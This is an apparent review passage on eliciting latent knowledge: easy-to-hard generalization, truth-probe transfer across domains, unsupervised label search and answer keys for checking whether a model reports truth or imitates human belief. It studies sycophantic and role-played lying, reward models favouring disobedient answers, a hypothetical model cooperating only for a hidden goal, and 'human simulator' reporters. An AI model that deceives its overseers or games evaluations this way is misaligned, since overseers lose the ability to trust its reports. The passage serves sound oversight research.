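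Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, perhaps by activating an internal representation of truthfulness that doesn't depend on difficulty. To test whether the examples only show the model the task's format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Hase told Filan that questions such as what colour the sky usually is accounted for perhaps half of the effect, though the results were noisy. The subject and level of the examples seemed to account for the rest. They also could not rule out that Llama-2 had seen some test questions and answers during its original training.

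### Judging harder solutions than one can write

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used separate models to write solutions and to judge them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, and gave the models worked solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones. The best judges scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

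The results supported this. Letting the judge weight the votes among many sampled solutions gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the harder levels. With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels. This bears on latent knowledge because a probe, like the judge, scores answers it did not produce.

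The researchers also used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning. The solver reached 34.0% accuracy, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which had trained on all levels. Nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning came on the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of some 260. A model fine-tuned on solutions from all five levels solved only 13.7% of the hard problems, so missing labels were probably not the reason such a small solver did poorly on them.

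The results were less favourable for chess. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy Lichess puzzles, which raised their average score over all puzzles but not their score on puzzles rated 2,000 or more.

### Ten levels instead of two

Kordi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overestimated transfer because they divided questions into only two or three groups. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. Results were broadly similar across seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest bin improved on other easy questions but fell off quickly from about the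 middle of the difficulty scale.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear against the claim that easy labels are almost as good as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained model but did not compare it with the improvement from training on other questions from the same bin, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain the easy labels captured. Their models had also already learned to follow instructions, so a few more examples may have had less left to elicit. Their hardest bins also contain the questions that models fail, regardless of who writes the labels.

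Transfer also depends on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on short planning problems and tested them on longer ones. Every method helped on the longer problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning worked best. But when the problems required the same procedure and were expressed differently, the gains almost vanished or became negative. Uncheckable questions may differ from checkable ones in both difficulty and how they are expressed, and a curve of accuracy against difficulty measures only the effect of difficulty.

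*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (August 2026) found that problem difficulty mattered little in a different kind of training, in which a student model wrote its own answers and was trained on a teacher model's predictions. Students trained on grade-school mathematics and students trained on very hard problems scored within two points of each other on average, and both generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture. However, the teacher could provide its signal on any problem, so this doesn't show what happens when supervision is available only up to some level of difficulty.

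### Training for a stronger evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* extrapolates from weaker evaluators to an ideal one by describing the evaluator in the prompt. The researchers tested this in two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its viewpoint. They then asked for articles under the label "UNBIASED". An automated grader rated 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 82.0% but refused more often.

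In the second, a model with 7 billion parameters had to tell users whether their answers to one-digit additions were right. A number *s* set how much the evaluator rewarded agreement with a wrong answer, while contradicting it always earned a reward of 1. Training used values of *s* between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test used a label for *s* = 0. On average, the model approved 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before.

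Neither experiment tests much extrapolation. An unbiased article lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model had examples on both sides. In the addition task, honest answers earned more reward than flattering ones whenever *s* was below 1, which was half of the training range, so training had already rewarded the best policy for *s* = 0. With an evaluator who knows things that no person knows, the best answers would differ from any in the training data.

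### A curve fitted to the checkable range

Suppose researchers place yes-or-no questions on a difficulty scale from 1 to 10, and people can label them reliably up to level 6. A method's accuracy falls smoothly from 98% at level 1 to 90% at level 6. The following curve, which has the same shape as the one in item response theory, fits all six points:

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − 0.3*d*))

Here *d* is the level. Extended to level 10, the curve predicts an accuracy of 73%.

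Now suppose the method is either a direct translator or a human simulator. Both make more reading errors on harder questions, at the rate given by the curve. The simulator imitates careful people who are always right up to level 6, but are wrong on 10% of the questions at level 7, 20% at level 8, and so on.

| Level | Careful people wrong | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% | 98% |
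| 2 | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 10% | 87% | 80% |
| 8 | 20% | 83% | 70% |
| 9 | 30% | 79% | 61% |
| 10 | 40% | 73% | 55% |

At level 8, for example, people are right 80% of the time, and the simulator reads their conclusion correctly 83.2% of the time. The simulator's answer is right when it correctly reads a conclusion that was right (0.832 × 0.8) or misreads one that was wrong (0.168 × 0.2), for a total accuracy of 70%.

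The two reporters score the same at every level that anyone can check. More labelled questions would narrow the margin of error around the predicted 73%, but that margin assumes the same formula holds beyond level 6.

Labelling errors near the limit would not give a warning either, because they lower the translator's score but not the simulator's. If 5% of the labels at level 6 are wrong, the translator agrees with only 86% of the labels (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), while the simulator still agrees with 90%. The honest method would therefore appear to fall below the curve.

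Studies that use increasingly hard questions can still detect failures unrelated to the limit of human judgment, such as a model's memory gradually weakening as facts become more obscure.

The published experiments all stay within this limit, using questions with known answers. A college physics question is hard for a third-grader and for most adults, but its author knew the answer. The answers were also known for the hardest competition problems and for the hardest quarter of the questions that Mallen and colleagues gave their "quirky" models. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

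### Hase's own account

Hase told Filan that he saw the work as measurement. Developers who can supervise an AI system on some tasks need a calibrated estimate of how it will behave on the others to decide whether, say, half-effective supervision is good enough for deployment. Hard test questions with known answers stand in for questions that people can't label.

He finds the results promising for a highly capable system that probably already knows how to do the task and only needs a nudge. He is more cautious about tasks that are new to the system as well. In older research, neural networks often failed to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. He suspects that recent language models do better because their original training already taught them many of the component skills.

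Filan also raised the possibility that a model might cooperate with people only while doing so served a hidden goal. Its good behaviour on supervised tasks would then be weak evidence of how it would behave on other tasks. Hase agreed that learning biology and learning to act on human values might generalize differently, since knowing biology is more clearly useful for predicting text. He wanted to see easy-to-hard experiments on values too, but pointed out that these would need scenarios where researchers could check whether the model had behaved well.

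## Transfer to held-out domains

Easy-to-hard studies vary the difficulty of the questions, but researchers can also vary the subject. They collect labelled questions from several domains, such as geography, medicine and law, train a probe on all but one, and test it on the one they left out. They repeat this for each domain. If the probe does well every time, they may treat questions they can't check as one more domain and expect it to do well there too.

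This argument assumes that the uncheckable domain is a random draw from the same pool as the checkable ones.

### Ten domains without a failure

Suppose a researcher has ten domains and counts an AUROC below 0.8 as a failure. She holds out each domain in turn, and the probe never fails. If *f* is the probe's chance of failing on any one domain, the calculation used earlier for 1,000 checkable questions becomes (1 − *f*)^10 = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 0.26. At 95% confidence, the chance of failure on the next domain could still be as high as about 26%.

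The bound is much looser than the 0.3% for 1,000 questions because the unit here is the domain. Even if the researcher has 1,000 labelled questions in each domain, which would make each of her ten scores precise, she has only ten observations of how the probe performs when the subject changes. To bring the bound down to 5%, she would need 59 domains without a failure.

Even the 26% bound is too low if the ten domains share something that the next one lacks. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one kind of fact, such as geography, and tested them on lies about two other kinds. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the lies in every domain followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. If the researcher's ten domains amount to only three independent ones, the bound rises to 63%.

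The uncheckable domain is also not a random draw, because it differs from the others in having questions that people can't settle. Suppose 80 of 100 domains are checkable, and a probe works in all 80 but fails in 10 of the other 20. It fails in 10% of all domains and 50% of uncheckable ones, but no sample of checkable domains would contain a failure. A related problem in medical research is spectrum bias, in which a test's accuracy depends on the mix of patients it is tried on.

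### Two early comparisons

The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 probes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using eight training algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers. It measured each probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From the 13th layer onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on datasets they had not seen. The best probe, trained on a topic-classification dataset, recovered 92.8% on average.

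These percentages can make a weak probe look better than it is. If the best probe reaches only 60% on some dataset, random guessing, at 50%, recovers 83% of that accuracy. A reader raised this in the comments, and the post's author replied that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible but that he had not published them.

The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers, and grouping them by how well probes transferred between them produced three clusters, one for each paper. Datasets from one paper covered different subjects, such as film reviews and news articles, but shared a prompt style. Transfer therefore depended at least partly on format, so the 18 datasets may count as far fewer in the bound above.

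The comments also discuss whether the probes detected truth or merely likely text. A researcher who had helped create some of the datasets suggested testing on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. The author agreed that this could separate truth from likelihood, but not truth from what people think.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, proposed a more systematic version of the test. They compared it to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel, because a method that transfers across many shifts people can measure is more likely to transfer across one they can't. They built 69 pairs of training and test domains and used them mainly to study reward models, classifiers that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better.

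Many transfers looked impressive. For example, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming tasks chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. But Clymer and colleagues also designed domains to expose particular mistakes. In one, the instruction forbids something but mentions a reward, such as $100, for doing it anyway. The reward models often preferred the disobedient response.

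The fine-tuned model was right 66% of the time on average across all the test domains. It agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more probable as text. It had apparently learned features that accompany good answers in ordinary material, rather than correctness itself, and this had not shown up on the history questions.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark called GENIES. The best method they tried, which uses the direction from the average activation of bad responses to that of good ones, scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15. This doesn't estimate how often transfer fails in general, because they had picked pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. A researcher who picked pairs like Python and history would find a much lower failure rate, and we can't tell from the data which selection better represents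 the questions whose answers we can't check.

Performance within a domain was also a poor guide to performance on new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% within a domain and the method based on averages 86%. On the new domains, fine-tuning improved on the crude rule by only 4 points and the method based on averages by 12, where matching the model's full capability would have meant an improvement of 48. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so a method that succeeds on them might still fail on tasks beyond human ability.

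### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, wrote or adapted true and false examples of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
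- **Ethical:** whether an action such as giving a jury correct information is wrong

Researchers trained linear probes for five kinds of truth on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

They then tried two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a made-up biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the expert favoured the answer the model had already given.

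For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. That label is debatable, given the doubts about whether role-play involves lying at all.

The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. This score is odd for expectation-inverted lying because the labels reverse the literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was defying the user's expectations would have scored near 1. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on plain statements, so it often reversed true and false.

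If sycophantic lying had been the domain without labels, a researcher could have trained a probe on each of the five kinds of truth, tested it on the other four, and gotten 20 encouraging results. The scores would not have revealed the risk of failure, but the bound would have, since five passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. This shows that one direction can separate true from false, or honest from deceptive, in every domain they had. But the training data included labelled examples of both kinds of lie, so this was not a held-out test. It doesn't show how a probe trained on everything except sycophantic lying would do on sycophantic lying.

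In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, and found average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. They then trained on three datasets at a time and tested on the fourth. The average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in the three older GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

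Further training can also reduce transfer. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models that developers trained from them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. A developer who validates a probe on one version of a model and uses it on the next therefore has to assume that the two versions are similar, as well as the domains.

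### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues looked for a property of the probes that explains which ones transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine explained only 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains (R² = 0.56).

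The cosine treats all activations as equally important, though many of them barely vary and so hardly affect a probe's scores. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account:

Similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which shows how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test items.

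Suppose a model has two activations that vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but their Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.98, because the first activation accounts for almost all the variance in both probes' outputs.

To predict how a probe will do on a new domain, Ying and colleagues trained a reference probe on that domain and computed the similarity between the two. The similarity predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² of at least 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. They also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line, assuming that the two answers are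 equally common and that a probe's scores for each are normally distributed. Both quantities then depend on how far apart the average scores for true and false items are, measured in standard deviations:

| Separation | AUROC | Similarity to the reference probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In each row, the AUROC is within about 0.02 of 0.5 + 0.56 × the similarity. The formula fits less well if one answer is much more common than the other, or if the reference probe is a difference between averages.

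The measure still requires labels in the new domain. Researchers can estimate the covariance matrix from unlabelled activations, but they need labelled examples to train the reference probe. Anyone who has those labels could calculate the AUROC directly. The measure therefore explains why a probe transferred but cannot predict transfer to a domain that nobody can label.

The follow-up suggests that an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search could supply the reference probe, so the prediction would need no labels. But Farquhar and colleagues showed that such a method may pick up a feature like Alice's opinion, and a high similarity would then mean that the transferred probe tracks her opinion too. Labels based on people's best guesses have a similar problem, because a human simulator would match a reference probe trained on them.

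### Negation, counting and the choice of layer

A held-out domain can be a different task on the same subject. Poulis and colleagues mostly used facts about the locations of cities and varied what a model had to do with them. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, their probes for plain statements reversed true and false on negated statements. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

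They explain this with two directions that other researchers had identified. True plain statements lie at one end of the polarity-dependent direction and true negated statements at the other, while all true statements lie at the same end of the general direction. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. A probe trained on plain statements can't distinguish the two directions, so only testing on negated statements revealed that the early layers were the wrong ones to probe.

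Probes transferred poorly to counting statements with more items, and using a later layer didn't fix this. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." With two cities, the model can check each one separately. A probe trained on those statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements with five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Transfer began to fail at three cities. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Problems with more cities or steps have longer sentences, so sentence length may account for part of these drops.

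Even the wording around a statement affected the probes. Probes trained without a question asking whether the statement was correct often lost accuracy when the prompt included one, and their directions differed greatly from those of probes trained with it. But the question helped some transfers between tasks. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to facts about cities when the question was absent, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when it was included.

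A researcher who held out only subjects, such as rivers or capitals, might have missed all of these failures. To catch them, she would also have to vary the operation, the prompt and the layer, and there is no complete list of what else could matter.

### One direction missed, or several notions of truth

These results may mean that models have a general truth direction, but that narrow training data fail to isolate it. A probe trained on one dataset learns a mixture of truth and other features that separate true from false answers in that dataset. Training on many datasets should cancel out those other features. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on a diverse collection of datasets often transferred to new tasks, and describes this as a positive sign that such a direction exists. The improvement Cho and colleagues got from joint training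 also fits this interpretation.

On the other reading, a model has several notions of truth, each tied to certain kinds of task. Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of probes also gives reason to suspect this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions and transferred only when the directions were aligned. The angles are weak evidence for this reading, since ordinary cosine similarity can be near 0 for probes that transfer almost perfectly. The failures of transfer are stronger evidence, but a probe may fail to transfer because it missed the general truth direction.

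A probe that works on every domain in its training data may have found a general representation of truth or combined several domain-specific ones. Suppose a model stores the truth of statements about geography, medicine, law and chemistry in four separate activations. Each activation is 1 for true statements on its subject, −1 for false ones and 0 for statements on other subjects. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 0) classifies statements about geography, medicine and law perfectly. It gives every chemistry statement a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. This model has no general representation of truth, although a single direction works for all three training subjects.

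Ying and colleagues think both readings are partly right, because general and domain-specific directions seem to exist side by side. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this several times. The first few directions worked across every domain. After they had removed these shared directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked there but were near chance elsewhere.

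To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses these directions, they also added them to its activations while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer, and the general direction reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, as in the example with four subjects. If so, it may not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use a representation for it to count as a belief.

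If a single direction tracks truth across domains, a researcher facing a domain without labels should train her probe on as many varied domains as she can. She can check her progress by testing on left-out domains, where scores should rise as she adds training domains. But she can't confirm that the probe will track the same direction in the new domain. More variety also would not rule out a human simulator, a probe that predicts what a human would believe rather than what the model knows.

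If there are several notions of truth, adding checkable domains may not help. The new domain may have its own direction, and finding it would take labels from that domain or other evidence about how the model represents truth there. A probe might also be reversed in the new domain. On HaluEval, a fifth question set with an unusual format, the TruthfulQA probes of Cho and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their averages for this reason, but they would have had no reason to exclude it without its labels.

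## Questions that people get wrong but that can still be scored

In most of the tests described so far, the people who wrote the labels knew the answers, so a method that reports human opinion could score as well as one that reports the truth. Researchers can tell the two methods apart using questions that people often get wrong, if the answer key doesn't depend on those people's judgment.

Suppose people answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A method that repeats their answers scores 60%. A method that scores 80% makes 20 mistakes, so it must correctly answer at least 20 of the 40 questions that people got wrong, which it could not do by repeating their answers.

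### Labels that predict one another

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) label a set of examples itself. The researchers then put the labelled examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. The method searches for labels with two properties:

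- **Mutual predictability:** the model can predict each label from all the others.
- **Logical consistency:** the labels don't contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

The search tries to maximize a score:

Score = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

Here the model assigns each label a probability given all the other examples and their labels, and *α* is a weight that usually starts at 50.

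For example, take four solutions to two sums, with two conflicting solutions to each. If the labels follow correctness, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9. The logarithms add up to −0.42, for a score of −21. Scrambled labels might get a probability of 0.5 each and score −139. But if every solution is labelled "true", the pattern is trivial to predict, and each label might get 0.99. That gives −2, minus 4 for the two contradictions (the formula counts each one twice), or −6. The useless labelling wins because the penalty is so small. Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

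1. Give random labels to a few examples (eight worked well) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

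With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth. This lets it recover from poor early labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy with these labels and 92.0% with the correct ones. On school mathematics solutions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.0% with these labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. Contrast-consistent search scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 67.0% on the mathematics solutions.

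TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, as a test of this kind requires, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset leaked information about the correct labels. The rule allowed two answers to a question to share a label only if their ground-truth labels matched, so if the model recognized one answer as false, the rule could reveal the labels of the others.

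### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Wen and colleagues also wanted a task on which models are much better than people. They paired blog posts by men with blog posts by women, using writers who had stated their gender, and the task was to say which post in each pair the man had written. Five experienced readers, all native speakers, labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. Internal coherence maximization reached about 80%, the same as prompting the model with correctly labelled examples. Prompting it with the readers' labels did worse.

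Shrivastava and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with different results:

| Source of the answers | Wen and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 60% | Not repeated |
| Llama 3.1 70B, asked directly | About 65% | About 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with correctly labelled examples | About 80% | About 78% |
| Internal coherence maximization | About 80% | Labels about 65% accurate at best, then 60% |

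The prompt may partly explain the higher score for direct questions. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. In the rerun, scores with labelled examples were only about three points higher than with direct questions, so there was little hidden ability left to elicit. Simpler methods closed that gap, including bootstrapped prompting, which Canavan and colleagues also tested, correcting contradictions between rounds.

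The failed rerun of internal coherence maximization is harder to explain. Shrivastava and colleagues used the official code and confirmed the settings with the original researchers, and they report that others had similar problems. Reporting the score from when the labels were most accurate would have required using the answer key to find that point, as in weak-to-strong training.

The task rules out one kind of human simulator, a method that repeats what readers like these five would say. Even the model's direct answers were more accurate than the readers', so this model was not simply imitating them. But the prompts did not make the readers' opinions prominent, so the model had no particular reason to report them. Fabien Roger, a co-author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wrote in a comment on the post announcing the paper that his excitement would depend on harder cases,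 such as when an AI knows very well what people want to hear and believes something else. He later became more doubtful that mutual predictability explained the results.

Labels that predict one another may still be false when people share a mistake. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyzes the method theoretically, along with debate between models and repeated self-labelling. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a measure of how plausible each set of answers is before any labels arrive. The most coherent answers are the ones this prior can describe most briefly. A model trained on human text may also be able to describe a common misconception briefly, because people who hold it tend to make related errors.

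### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected their method, internal coherence maximization, to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they labeled that one the better poem. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the sun with the model's concept of a good poem.

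Only the experimenters knew the answer key here, so the failure is little evidence about whether the method can find facts the model knows. It does show that the method finds a concept the model already associates with the question, which may not be the one the researcher intended. As with the methods that tracked political leaning, researchers could detect the failure only by checking against the answer key.

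### Where else answer keys come from

**Resolved forecasts.** Nobody can look up the outcome of next month's election yet, but predictions about it can be scored after the vote. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) had language models predict events that came after their training data ended, with an average of 38 days between the prediction and the outcome. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asked models for probabilities on prediction markets in the same way. In both papers, the outcomes provide labels that don't depend on what experts expected.

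*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses resolved forecasts to test a probe trained on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probe predicts whether the model's answer will turn out to be correct. It ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no better than the model's stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758), but its probabilities were better calibrated. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the model's stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

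On a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. Activations can therefore hold information that the stated confidence leaves out. But a model can't know the future, so a probe can at best recover the model's estimate of the odds. Individual outcomes are also noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament, so a useful test needs many questions.

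**Machine-checked proofs.** Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and that nobody had independently verified the claims. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had Lean versions by then, and a researcher who wants an answer key would do better to use only those.

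Even a Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the conjecture mathematicians care about. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geometric analysis. The paper's version of one problem allowed a constant to be zero, and with that value the equation imposed no real condition. The model's answer was correct for the problem as written but did not settle the intended one. Some of the paper's Lean proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's standard library doesn't yet include.

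**Laboratory results.** Experiments can provide correct answers that no expert could have guessed. Since 1994, the organizers of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures, have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors submit predictions before the structures are published. The same arrangement would work for a probe that reads whether a model believes a given protein will bind to a drug, though each answer might take weeks of laboratory work.

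**Exact computation.** Running a program shows what it prints, even if the program is too long for a person to trace. Computers have also worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including some wins that take more than 500 moves and that no grandmaster would see. These answers are easy to obtain, nearly free of error and available by the million. But the questions are artificial, and a model may not know the answers.

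### Readings written down in advance

None of the studies above scored a probe on such questions before the answers were known. Wen and colleagues already had the bloggers' genders, and Sarfati and colleagues used forecasting questions that had already resolved. Both groups could therefore have used the answers to choose a layer, a prompt or a type of probe, as researchers do even with label-free methods.

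The nearest case is a study by Khaitan and colleagues, if asking a model counts as an elicitation method. On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them until 1 September. The researchers removed 13 problems that had already been solved or were badly stated. The stated probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9.

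The probabilities still carried some information. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or above but only 5 of the other 70. With nine successes, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.9 for the AUROC. The probabilities also estimated the model's own chances of success, not whether each conjecture was true.

A similar test for a probe could go like this:

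1. Collect several hundred yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer yet but that a fixed procedure will settle. Forecasting questions are one source. Another is *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, which a system can settle by proving either the statement or its negation.
2. Record what people expect, using market prices or a survey of specialists.
3. Fix the model, the prompt, the layer and the probe, including which end of its scale means "true". Publish the readings with a date.
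4. Score every question that has been settled by a date chosen in advance, and report how many have not.
5. Look separately at the questions on which the probe and the people disagreed.

Suppose a probe and the specialists disagree on 40 of 200 questions, and the probe is right on 28 of them. If the two were equally likely to be right on each of the 40, the chance of the probe getting at least 28 right would be below 1%. A second version of the test could state the specialists' opinion in the prompt, which is closer to the case Roger described.

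Forecasts suit this design better than conjectures because nearly all of them resolve on schedule. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, 75 of the 100 conjectures were still open at the end. A probe scored only on the settled ones would be tested on the problems that were easiest to settle. OpenAI's manuscripts are also a selected sample, since the company published the results it judged significant.

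Even a reporter that scored perfectly might only be predicting what careful people will conclude once the evidence is in. On an election forecast, it would answer with what people will believe after the election, which is also the truth, so no answer key could distinguish it from an honest reporter. With the SmartVault's perfect fake, people never find out, so the same reporter would answer that the diamond is safe. Answer keys of this kind can therefore rule out a simulator of present opinion but not a simulator of eventual opinion.

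### Short questions and long ones

Most questions with answer keys are short, objective and closed, such as who wrote a blog post or whether a conjecture is true. People who supervise advanced AI may instead want to know whether a research plan is sound, or whether a large codebase contains deliberate sabotage. Answering such questions takes many separate judgments, and a method that reads each short fact correctly might still miss how the facts fit together.

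Some of the questions have no agreed answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied internal coherence maximization to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They note that ground truth for these judgments is hard to construct because people hold different moral frameworks. They still tested the method on three benchmarks, so their scores measure agreement with the people who labelled those benchmarks.

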